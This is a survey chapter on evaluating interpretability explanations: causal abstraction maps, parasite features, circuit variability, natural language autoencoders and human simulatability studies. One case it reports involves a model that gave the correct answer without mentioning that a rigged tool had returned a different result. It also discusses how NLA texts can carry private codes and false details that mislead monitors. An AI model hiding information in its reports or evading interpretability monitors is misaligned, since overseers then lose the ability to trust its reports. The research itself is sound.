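Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the test is empty. For any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, some map makes every interchange intervention come out as the algorithm predicts, under five assumptions:

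1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
4. The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the theorem holds because the map can contain the algorithm. By the second assumption, an activation identifies the input that produced it, so the map can work like a lookup table that converts each activation into the values the algorithm's variables have on that input. A swap may create a combination of values that no real input has. The reverse map still has to convert this combination into an activation, and by the third assumption it can be built to return one that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The table has room for these extra entries because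 the inputs are countable. This construction works almost regardless of how the network normally computes its answer.

The theorem proves only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find one. In one task, a small network sees two pairs of objects and has to answer yes if both pairs match or if neither does. The algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. With a sufficiently complex map, interchange intervention accuracy exceeded 80% even on an untrained network with random weights. In trained networks, the variables seemed much harder to find in the third layer than in the first two when the map was a rotation, but with a complex map they were almost equally easy to find in all three.

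Sutter and colleagues then tested language models on sentences like the one about Mary and John at the shop. Their algorithm has one variable, which records the order in which the names appear. The complex maps aligned it almost perfectly with randomly initialised Pythia models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. For the largest model, the alignment was near perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps.

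The search failed for an algorithm that copies the first object and computes the answer from the copy. Accuracy stayed around 50% even with the complex map, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that the map was not powerful enough. So despite the theorem, a researcher may not find a perfect map for every algorithm in practice. A high score from a powerful map is still weak evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

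They call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes in other ways, but allowing any map makes it possible to fit almost any algorithm. Researchers have not agreed on which maps to allow between these extremes.

### Linear maps can also mislead

Using only linear maps doesn't fully remove the risk. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network and make them look like one variable. The paper's thought experiment adds a neuron to a language model with ordinary English grammar. The neuron records the gender of a sentence's subject but, like the idle neuron in the XOR example, has no outgoing connections.

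Suppose the neuron's activation is −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman". Another direction controls the verb. Its value is −1 for both subjects, which are singular, and the model writes a plural verb when the value is above 0. A map can define a new coordinate halfway between these two directions. Copying this coordinate from the sentence about the woman into the sentence about the man adds 3 along both directions. The verb direction's value rises from −1 to 2, and the model writes "are" instead of "is". The swap makes it look as if the model chooses the verb by the subject's gender, although the gender neuron has no effect on the model's output.

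A parasite feature is a combination of this kind. It needs one direction that separates the inputs into two classes and another, causally unrelated direction that steers the output. By a theorem in *Parasite Features*, an invertible linear map can always combine them if

gap / spread > (*m* + *t*) / (2*d*)

The two classes lie beyond −*d* and *d* along the separating direction, and the output switches beyond −*t* and *t* along the steering direction. The largest absolute value of any activation along the steering direction is *m*. To push an activation far enough to change the output, the map may have to magnify the difference between the classes by the factor on the right. This also magnifies the differences within a class (the spread) by the same factor, and they must stay smaller than the distance from any activation to the point where the output switches (the gap). A similar theorem holds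 for rotations, under stricter conditions.

Real models contain suitable directions. Sutter and colleagues used maps that rotate the activations and then apply a further linear map to only two coordinates. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, they found a feature through which the subject's gender appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Checking the intact model's outputs would refute this explanation, because the model prefers a singular verb after both "the man" and "the woman".

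Their second case would pass that check. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and a published interpretability benchmark had suggested that it might use a variable for carrying the one. Adding 27 and 64 requires a carry, but adding 18 and 11 does not. If the model has such a variable, copying it from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not produce this effect reliably, but the slightly more flexible maps could.

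Two further tests suggested that the carry feature was a parasite. In the first, the team moved activations around the plane of the two coordinates and recorded how the answers changed. Inputs with a carry differed from those without one along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. For a genuine feature, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the matching verb. In the second test, the team deleted both coordinates, and the model still added correctly 98.8% of the time, compared with 99.1% before. This test is inconclusive because other parts of the model may have compensated for the deletion. The model may also carry the one using a variable that linear maps can't find. Even so, a successful swap had made the wrong feature look right in a test of a hypothesis that researchers had seriously proposed.

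### Different circuits with the same function

Explanations that look different sometimes describe the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied the circuits that language models use to continue repeated text. They kept the task fixed and varied only how common the tokens were. For each of four frequency bands and one mixed set of tokens, they ran a standard search algorithm three times. The algorithm tests connections one at a time and removes those that hardly affect the output. Across five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this produced 75 circuits.

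The circuits differed considerably between frequency bands, and those for rare tokens were usually larger. But repeated searches on the same band also gave different circuits. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared on average 39% of their combined connections, and two from different bands shared 37%. The differences between bands may therefore not show that the models process rare and common tokens differently.

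Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences mattered. They added the connections that appeared only in one band's circuits to those that all the circuits shared. The resulting gain in accuracy on other bands was 81% to 97% as large as the gain on the original band. In the four larger models, copying an activation from a prompt with rare tokens into one with common tokens, or the reverse, transferred the right answer at least 94% of the time, about as often as copying between prompts in the same band.

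These tests can detect real differences. The team trained small transformers either to copy an answer from the prompt or to recall it from a memorised table, depending on the first token. Direct ablation confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules, copying and recall. In these models, circuits for different rules shared 21% of their connections, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the same rule. Adding the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

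The circuits for repeated text were not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rare tokens got 92.1% of answers right on common tokens, but circuits found with common tokens got only 71.7% right on rare ones. The team attributes this to the rare-token circuits being larger, and the pattern did not recur in a second task on subject–verb agreement. The study compared only connections between whole components, so it could have missed specialisation at particular positions in the text or among features inside a component.

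A single extracted circuit is therefore best seen as one sample from a set of circuits that do the same job. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. In the four larger models, the connections found for at least three of the five sets of tokens performed almost as well as the full circuits. This makes the choice of where to locate the mechanism much less arbitrary, but several algorithms might still describe what the shared circuit computes.

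### Restricting the map or charging for complexity

Philosophers faced a similar problem long before neural networks became common. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, under loose definitions of running a program, almost any physical object runs almost any program. Other philosophers usually replied that the object's causal structure must match the program's, and causal abstraction is a precise version of that requirement. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues shows that the requirement is too weak if researchers may choose any map between the network and the program.

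The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps. One argument for this is that later parts of a network can easily extract linearly encoded information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) lists successful linear analyses of arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and other tasks. But some small recurrent networks that repeat sequences use a vector's direction to encode a symbol and its length to encode the symbol's position, and a linear map can't separate the two. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that required a non-linear map.

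This makes linearity a reasonable starting point, but a researcher who considers only linear maps can't treat a failed search as evidence that the variable is absent. Parasite features show that a successful search can also be wrong. Restricting the maps further, to rotations, would have avoided the false carry feature in Llama, but would have left researchers with no account of how the model carries.

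A restriction need not fix every coordinate. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, consider explanations that assign each concept to a block of coordinates. They prove that researchers can rewrite the coordinates within a block in any reversible way without disturbing any such explanation, and can reorder coordinates if they keep track of which block each belongs to. Mixing blocks can break the explanation. For example, suppose two bits *x*₁ and *x*₂ form separate blocks, and we replace *x*₁ with *x*₁ XOR *x*₂. Setting the original *x*₁ to 0 now requires copying the second coordinate into the first, so the intervention depends on the current value of *x*₂. Researchers can therefore safely ignore some ambiguity, but they first need to know the right blocks.

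Another option is to allow complex maps but count their complexity against the explanation, as description-length methods do for probes. Some evidence supports this. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, a map with eight layers worked even before the model was trained, while maps with one or two layers became accurate only as the model learned. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only at the end of training, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

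But nobody has a principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers never settled the same question about probes. Simplicity also failed to single out one explanation of the XOR network, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. A complexity penalty would not have flagged the carry feature either, since the map needed only a small linear adjustment to two coordinates.

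### New inputs and random networks

A map that only memorises the right answers should fail on inputs unlike its training inputs. Sutter and colleagues saw this failure when they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another. Its accuracy was low, although similar maps had been nearly perfect on new sentences with familiar names.

Geiger and colleagues make generalisation central to their reply. They accept that, with unrestricted maps, a network implements every algorithm the theorem covers. Each map still shows how to control the network in the way the algorithm describes. But they deny that every such algorithm is a good explanation, because people usually want to know what a network will do on new inputs or after more training, rather than just explain a fixed list of outputs from a network that will never change.

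Their example is a child who can tell whether two pairs of pictured faces are alike in the same sense. If the child compares the faces within each pair and then compares the results, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces in one pair. If the child fails with arrows, the original explanation was too general. On this view, the choice of map also depends on the purpose, and a map that reflects how the network works is more likely to extend to new cases.

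The result of testing an explanation on new cases depends on which cases the researcher chooses. The parasite features passed tests on held-out examples of the same kind, so testing on new examples is not enough by itself. If a network uses a trick that works only for certain names, a correct account of the trick will fail on other names, just as a memorised map would.

An easier check is to compare the score with that of a randomly initialised network, similar to the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang introduced for probes. If the same search succeeds on the random network, the score mostly measures the power of the map. This check would have shown that the near-perfect scores on the Pythia models mostly reflected the map's power. It probably would not detect parasite features, because directions that control a verb or an answer in arithmetic mostly result from training. A trained network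 can also score higher than a random one without using the algorithm the researcher proposed.

### Whether there has to be one explanation

The last option is to stop requiring a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if each helps people predict or control the network. There is a precedent in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. Méloux and colleagues also recognise that people often want a single coherent account to feel that they understand something, and that current criteria can't guarantee one.

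In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to work with sets of explanations. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test whether two networks have equivalent explanations, they create variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour. They then compare the internal representations of each network's variants with those of both original networks. The equivalence score is close to 1 if the variants resemble both networks about equally, and lower if they resemble their own network more.

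They tried this on 600 transformers built to detect whether ten numbers were a reordering of 1 to 10. The transformers used six known methods, four based on sorting and two on counting. Scores were high between transformers that used the same method, but averaged 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting. For the sentences about Mary and John, scores were 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in each family. If a small model shares its mechanism with a large one, researchers could study the small one instead. But the test doesn't identify the mechanism, so someone still has to explain at least one of the models.

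Accepting several explanations does little harm when they agree about everything a person wants to predict. The choice matters more when they lead people to expect different things in an untested case. In the XOR network that fits both A and B, suppose a developer wants to delete the neuron that copies *a*. Someone who relies on B would expect the network to fail, because R and S depend on which bit is on, while someone who relies on A would expect it to keep working, because P and Q do not. The network would still get all four inputs right, so relying on B would give the wrong prediction even though both explanations had passed every swap.

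## Explanations in words that are scored by reconstruction

An explanation in plain English seems to avoid the problem of choosing a map between an algorithm and a network, because people can read it directly. Researchers still have to check whether it is right, and they usually do so by testing what it predicts, which in this case is an activation inside the network rather than the network's output.

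### Descriptions of single neurons

The OpenAI project that Cammarata started was the first to do this on a large scale. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL and score its own descriptions:

1. GPT-4 sees passages of text with the neuron's activation at each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
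2. Given only the description, GPT-4 guesses the neuron's activation at each token of ten passages. The neuron was very active on five of them, and the other five are random.
3. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations.

Most descriptions scored poorly, but more than 1,000 neurons had one that scored at least 0.8. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of these high-scoring descriptions on new sentences. The neurons fired on only 64% of the words that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only half of what the neurons fired on. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

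Huang and colleagues explain how a false description can score so well. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and GPT-4 describes it as responding to the years 2000 and 2001. The five passages on which the neuron is very active all contain "2000", so the mistake can lower the score only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 does, the chance of catching the mistake is about 0.5%.

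OpenAI acknowledges in its summary, published under the same title, that a high-scoring description may capture only a correlation and fail on unfamiliar text. It also notes that the descriptions cover what makes a neuron fire but not what the neuron then does. A neuron that fires on full stops might lead later layers to capitalize the next word, or it might help to count sentences, and its activations would be the same in either case.

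Huang and colleagues tested the neurons' effects with interchange interventions. For example, they swapped a supposed year neuron's value between prompts that ask for the year after a given one. They found no evidence that the neurons played the causal roles their descriptions implied. This result is fairly weak evidence against the descriptions, because Shone and Dunlap found that changing a model's answer about a fact usually takes many neurons.

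### A round trip through English

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole activation instead of one neuron. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a short English text. Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works:

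1. Run the model under study on some text and take its activation *h* at one token, usually about two thirds of the way through the layers. Rescale *h* to length 1.
2. Give *h* to the verbalizer, a copy of the model that receives the activation in place of a word in its prompt. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages about it.
3. Give only this text to the reconstructor, a second copy of the model without the later layers. It produces an estimate *ĥ* of the original activation.
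4. Measure the error, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², and use it to train both copies. Ordinary regression moves the reconstructor's estimates closer to *h*. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes the texts that led to smaller errors more likely.

Anthropic's plain-language announcement *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction. This applies the prediction standard to activations, and accurate reconstruction is also the training objective.

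The objective doesn't require readable text. Untrained copies of the model produce nonsense when they receive an activation as if it were a word, and in some early runs that started from such copies, the text became garbled even as the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added two safeguards. The first is a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of each one. The verbalizer then learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses. The second is a penalty during reinforcement learning that grows as the verbalizer's choice of words drifts from what it learned in the warm start.

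The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation, so always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The warm start alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. After full training, NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. These scores are impressive for a text of a few hundred words, but FVE measures distances between activations, and Gurnee's work on sparse autoencoders showed that errors of the same size can degrade a network's outputs by very different amounts.

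### How much of the text is true

Researchers can check an NLA's explanations against the text the model was reading, though they can't directly check what an activation means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to split explanations from the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 into claims and compare each one with the original passage. About 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for other details. The false claims were usually related to the passage. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the explanation included the name of a chronicle that wasn't in the passage.

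*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results for the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the preceding text. In one example, the passage gave a person's stage name and real name. The NLA's explanation correctly said that the passage was about a real name, but gave three different names, all wrong. The judge saw only the preceding text, so it may have counted some correct statements about what the model predicted would come next as unsupported.

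Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. That difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims increased and the writing got worse as reconstruction improved. An index combining these two problems correlated with FVE at 0.78 to 0.96. The texts also became more useful for distinguishing a passage from a similar one with a different meaning, so training made them both more informative and less accurate.

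### An NLA trained on false statements

The clearest evidence that an explanation can score well on reconstruction without being true comes from a replication on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites it as a case where high reconstruction scores accompany poor explanations. The replication team used Anthropic's released code to train two NLAs. They trained one normally. For the other, they told Claude to replace its guesses in the warm start with false statements related to the text. They then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the claims both NLAs made about 1,000 new texts. They call a claim "plausible" rather than "true" if it is true of the text, because nobody knows whether it is also true of the model's computation.

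| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs are almost equally good by FVE, but one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Reinforcement learning also made the normal NLA less plausible than it had been after the warm start.

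The same team tested whether training removes irrelevant content. They added a sentence to each of Claude's guesses, saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer reliably repeated the sentence after the warm start, but stopped within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the run. In a second version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into its guesses through metaphors, which should be harder to remove. Only 9% of the texts still mentioned Carthage after 100 steps, and 0.6% after 200.

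The difference between these results makes sense given what helps the reconstructor. The texts were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation wastes some of them. A false statement can still help if it varies with the activation.

The team suggested two ways mostly false texts could produce good reconstructions. First, a few true parts may be enough. Claude usually quoted the last word of a snippet correctly even when told to write only false statements. Earlier work had found that removing the final paragraph of an NLA's text, which deals with that last word, ruins the reconstruction, while removing the other two hardly affects it. An NLA the team trained using only the final paragraphs of Claude's guesses reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false statements may follow a pattern. If the verbalizer makes similar mistakes about similar texts, the reconstructor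 can learn what each kind of mistake indicates.

These experiments used one small, dated model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's configuration. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 made true claims much more often, so the proportions may not carry over to larger models. But its FVE was 0.61, lower than for either NLA in the replication. Comparisons between NLAs for different models are rough, but this one gives no reason to use FVE as a measure of truth.

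### False details and private codes

Work on other NLAs supports both suggested causes. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed 1,517 specific claims from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B to false alternatives, one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction, though the true share of claims that matter is probably higher because the test isn't very sensitive. Paraphrasing the whole text had little effect on the reconstruction, but masking its content words ruined it, so Dingeto concludes that the score depends mainly on the gist. Probes also had more trouble recovering specific facts from the model's activations than recovering the gist. The verbalizer may therefore invent details partly because the activation doesn't contain the real ones.

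Another researcher trained an NLA on Qwen3.6-27B and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Replacing all the names, numbers and quotations in its texts lowered FVE by 0.22, while replacing the topics and styles lowered it by only 0.07. About 90% of the specific claims were false, so the reconstructor was relying on false details. The two findings are compatible if the details overlap, because the reconstructor can then use the others when one is changed. Replacing all the names together also changes the apparent subject. For example, a text that mentions Bing Maps and Redmond no longer suggests Microsoft if those names are replaced with Stripe and Austin.

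False details can also become a private code. Dingeto built artificial stories in which every fact was known and trained small NLAs on them. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to depend on some false wording. An independently trained reconstructor reading the same texts still relied on the true claims but depended much less on the false wording, so the false wording was a convention between the two models that had trained together.

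Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their NLAs by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, which is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording. These tests don't rule out codes that remain after translation, such as consistently naming the wrong king for a certain kind of historical text.

Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can rule out such conventions. Let *V* be the verbalizer, *R* the reconstructor, and σ a rule that swaps texts, for example by exchanging "rabbit" and "mouse" everywhere. If the verbalizer applies the rule after writing and the reconstructor reverses it before reading, then

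(*R* ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ *V*) = *R* ∘ *V*

where ∘ means that the step on the right comes first. The reconstruction is exactly the same, but a person who takes the text literally would now believe that the model was thinking of a mouse. The proof shows only that this is possible. In practice the warm start and the penalty pull the verbalizer towards ordinary English, but then those safeguards, and not the score, are the reason to expect that "rabbit" means rabbit.

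### Identifying an activation and describing it

Even a text in ordinary English with no false details could score well without explaining anything. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, distinguish identifying an activation from describing what it does. Their example is a text that describes an activation as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation and may be enough to reconstruct it. The second part is a claim about the activation's role. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction, whether or not they were true.

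They compare this to a witness who describes a suspect well enough for the police to find him. Finding him doesn't confirm the witness's account of what he did that night.

The obvious reply is that Anthropic has changed a model's behaviour by editing these texts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model completed with a line ending in "rabbit". At the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second, the NLA's text already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in this text. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and computed

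Δ = *R*(edited text) − *R*(original text)

They then added a multiple of Δ to the model's activation at that point. With a large enough multiple, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

Adding a direction linked to the word "mouse" might simply make the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoided this problem. The prompt asked for an odd number but indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's texts and steered the model in the same way, it gave odd numbers much more often. The edit contained no odd numbers, so the direction must have affected something that influences the choice. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt.

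Šekrst and Geld accept both results but argue that neither supports the reconstruction score. The researchers learned what the activation did by changing it and watching the model's output, as in the experiment that replaced Texas with California. The score would have been just as high for a false text that led to the same reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld also question how much the second experiment shows about the model's beliefs, because a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain outputs, could respond to the edit in the same way.

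This argument shows only that the scores of NLAs are no evidence that their descriptions of activations are correct; the descriptions could still be correct. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured accuracy only for claims about the input text, so the accuracy of claims about an activation's role is still largely unknown.

Denamganaï's experiments on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B show a similar gap between identifying and describing. A language model wrote a short true account of each of about 90 conversations, then made false versions by changing one or two claims. Automated judges with access to the NLA's text ranked the accounts. Scores are scaled so that 0% matches the judge's performance when given evidence from the wrong conversation and 100% is a perfect ranking.

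For Qwen, judges scored 58% to 74% when the alternatives were accounts of other conversations. When the alternatives were altered versions of the true account, a language model reading the NLA's text scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. The same model scored 92% to 100% when it could read the conversation. Judges could therefore usually identify the right conversation from the NLA's text, but could seldom tell what was said in it.

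In another test, Denamganaï compared the model's answers to a multiple-choice question with and without a hint in the prompt. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer, but the NLA's texts never mentioned the hint. The texts therefore left out information about the model's processing that was in the activation and that nobody could find by reading the conversation.

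### Outside checks and better rewards

Anthropic's researchers don't treat a reconstruction score as proof. They read NLA texts for recurring themes, give more weight to claims that appear at several tokens, and try to confirm their findings with other methods. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The NLA's texts referred to Russian long before the reply began, even before the user's message mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected faulty training data and later found translated prompts paired with untranslated replies.

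In another case, the user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code execution tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and a separate method for tracing causes inside the network supported this.

Used like this, an NLA provides hypotheses, and a false one wastes only the time it takes to reject it. Šekrst and Geld agree with this advice for ordinary behaviour but object that independent checks are missing where people most want to use NLAs. Researchers knew the right answer in the auditing tests where NLAs helped investigators, because they had planted the model's motive, but nobody knows the hidden aims of a real model. The objection is strongest for claims about beliefs and intentions. Researchers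 can still test some predictions of those claims by steering the model, although several explanations may predict the same result.

Changing the reward might make the texts more reliable. The researcher who trained an NLA on Qwen3.6-27B added a reward term for the share of names, numbers and similar details in the text that also appeared in the original passage. After 800 more training steps, this share rose from 12% to 42%, while FVE stayed almost the same (0.413 before and 0.419 after). So a good reconstruction did not require the false details, although the reconstructor had relied on them. The rise in accuracy is partly guaranteed, because the NLA was trained on that measure. In a more independent check, language models compared texts from before and after the extra training and picked the later ones 84% of the time.

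The new term counts only exact matches, so it can't assess a claim about what the model intends. Lek and colleagues also worry that rewarding agreement with the source text would make explanations less faithful to what the activation contains. Dingeto instead tried rewarding claims that the reconstruction depends on, but this failed. The verbalizer raised its score by merging and rearranging sentences, while the share of specific claims that mattered to the reconstruction didn't change.

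Lek and colleagues instead made the prediction task richer. Suppose an activation can point up, down, left or right with equal probability, and a text correctly states that it is horizontal. The average of left and right is zero, as is the average of all four directions, so the reconstructor's best single guess is the same with or without the text, and the verbalizer gets no credit for a true and useful statement. In their version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and uses the text to help remove the noise. If the noisy copy could be either up or right, the text rules out up.

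Across three models, this reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78–84% to 61–73%, with little change in how useful the texts were. A better test of prediction can therefore make explanations more accurate, but most claims were still unsupported or contradicted, and the reward still doesn't measure whether a claim is true.

Šekrst and Geld propose keeping the two parts of each text separate, so that readers can see which claims only identify the activation and which describe its role. For a claim about its role, they suggest repeating the rabbit experiment. A researcher would edit the claim and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score provides no support for the claim. If it does, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim implies. This takes little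 extra work once someone has trained the NLA, but a failed test would be hard to interpret, since steering worked only about half the time even in Anthropic's example.

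## Whether people can understand and use the explanation

An explanation in plain English can still teach the reader nothing about the network. Researchers have used three kinds of test to find out whether people understand an explanation. They ask people to rate the explanation, which measures satisfaction. They ask people to predict what the network will do on new inputs, which measures simulatability. Or they give people a task, such as correcting the network's mistakes, and see whether the explanation helps.

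Satisfaction is close to plausibility, while simulatability is usually the difference

gain = accuracy of predictions with the explanation − accuracy without it

This is still output prediction, but a person makes the prediction. The score therefore depends on both the explanation and the reader, including what the reader already knows and can remember.

### Students predicting a classifier

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates, who gave 2,166 answers. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The explanations were LIME's word or feature weights, a rule that almost guarantees the prediction, a series of edits to the input that reverses the prediction, a similar known case (a prototype), and a combination of all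 four.

In forward simulation, students studied 16 examples with the network's answers and predicted its answers to new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. The network was wrong on half of the inputs, so a student who always gave the correct answer would score 50%. In counterfactual simulation, students saw an input and the network's answer, and predicted its answer to an altered version of the input, first without and then with an explanation of the original answer. Students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for the network's answer.

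| Explanation | Reviews: gain in points | Reviews: rating | Income: gain in points | Income: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | 4.8 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Rule | 1.7 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Series of edits | −1.9 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| All four combined | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.3 | 5.1 |

Each gain has a margin of error of about 9 to 13 points, and only LIME's gain on the income data is clearly above zero. When Hase and Bansal grouped the answers by type of test instead, only prototypes clearly helped, by 9.5 points in counterfactual simulation. Two of the 20 comparisons were therefore significant, and chance alone would produce one on average.

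The ratings did not predict which explanations helped. On the income data, students gave the combined explanation the second-highest rating, although it hardly improved their predictions. Across individual answers about film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

An explanation can be correct and still not help. In one failure, the network judged the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive, and the rule gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary". The rule covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it gave students no way to predict the network's new answer.

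### A transparent model and its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested a case in which the explanation was certainly true. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple linear formula, which used either two facts about each apartment (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some people saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation differed.

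The formula was the model itself, so people who could see it had a perfect explanation by the standards of output fidelity and causal faithfulness. Those who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing the model's predictions, but those who saw all eight coefficients did worst, behind even the people who saw no formula.

Being able to predict the model did not help people use it. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, but people who saw the two-fact formula followed it no more closely than people who saw an eight-fact model as a black box. The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the formula greatly overpriced because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

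The result held in a second experiment with prices closer to the American average. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment. In the last experiment, they added a note pointing out the unusual layout, and the difference almost disappeared. An explanation can therefore make a model easier to predict and its errors harder to notice, so a study of simulatability can't replace a test of people's actual task.

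### Language models that explain themselves

In recent studies, a language model often writes the explanation of its own answer, and the reader is usually another language model. The largest of these studies, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions. The two questions in a pair differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. Most of the questions came from data on topics such as heart disease, income and employees leaving a company, and some were moral dilemmas.

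Five other models predicted each model's answer to the second question. They always saw its answer to the first question, and saw its explanation of that answer only in one of two conditions. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, the normalised gain is one third. The normalised gain was positive for every model, ranging from 11% to 37%, which corresponds to 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. It varied by subject, from 6% on the moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

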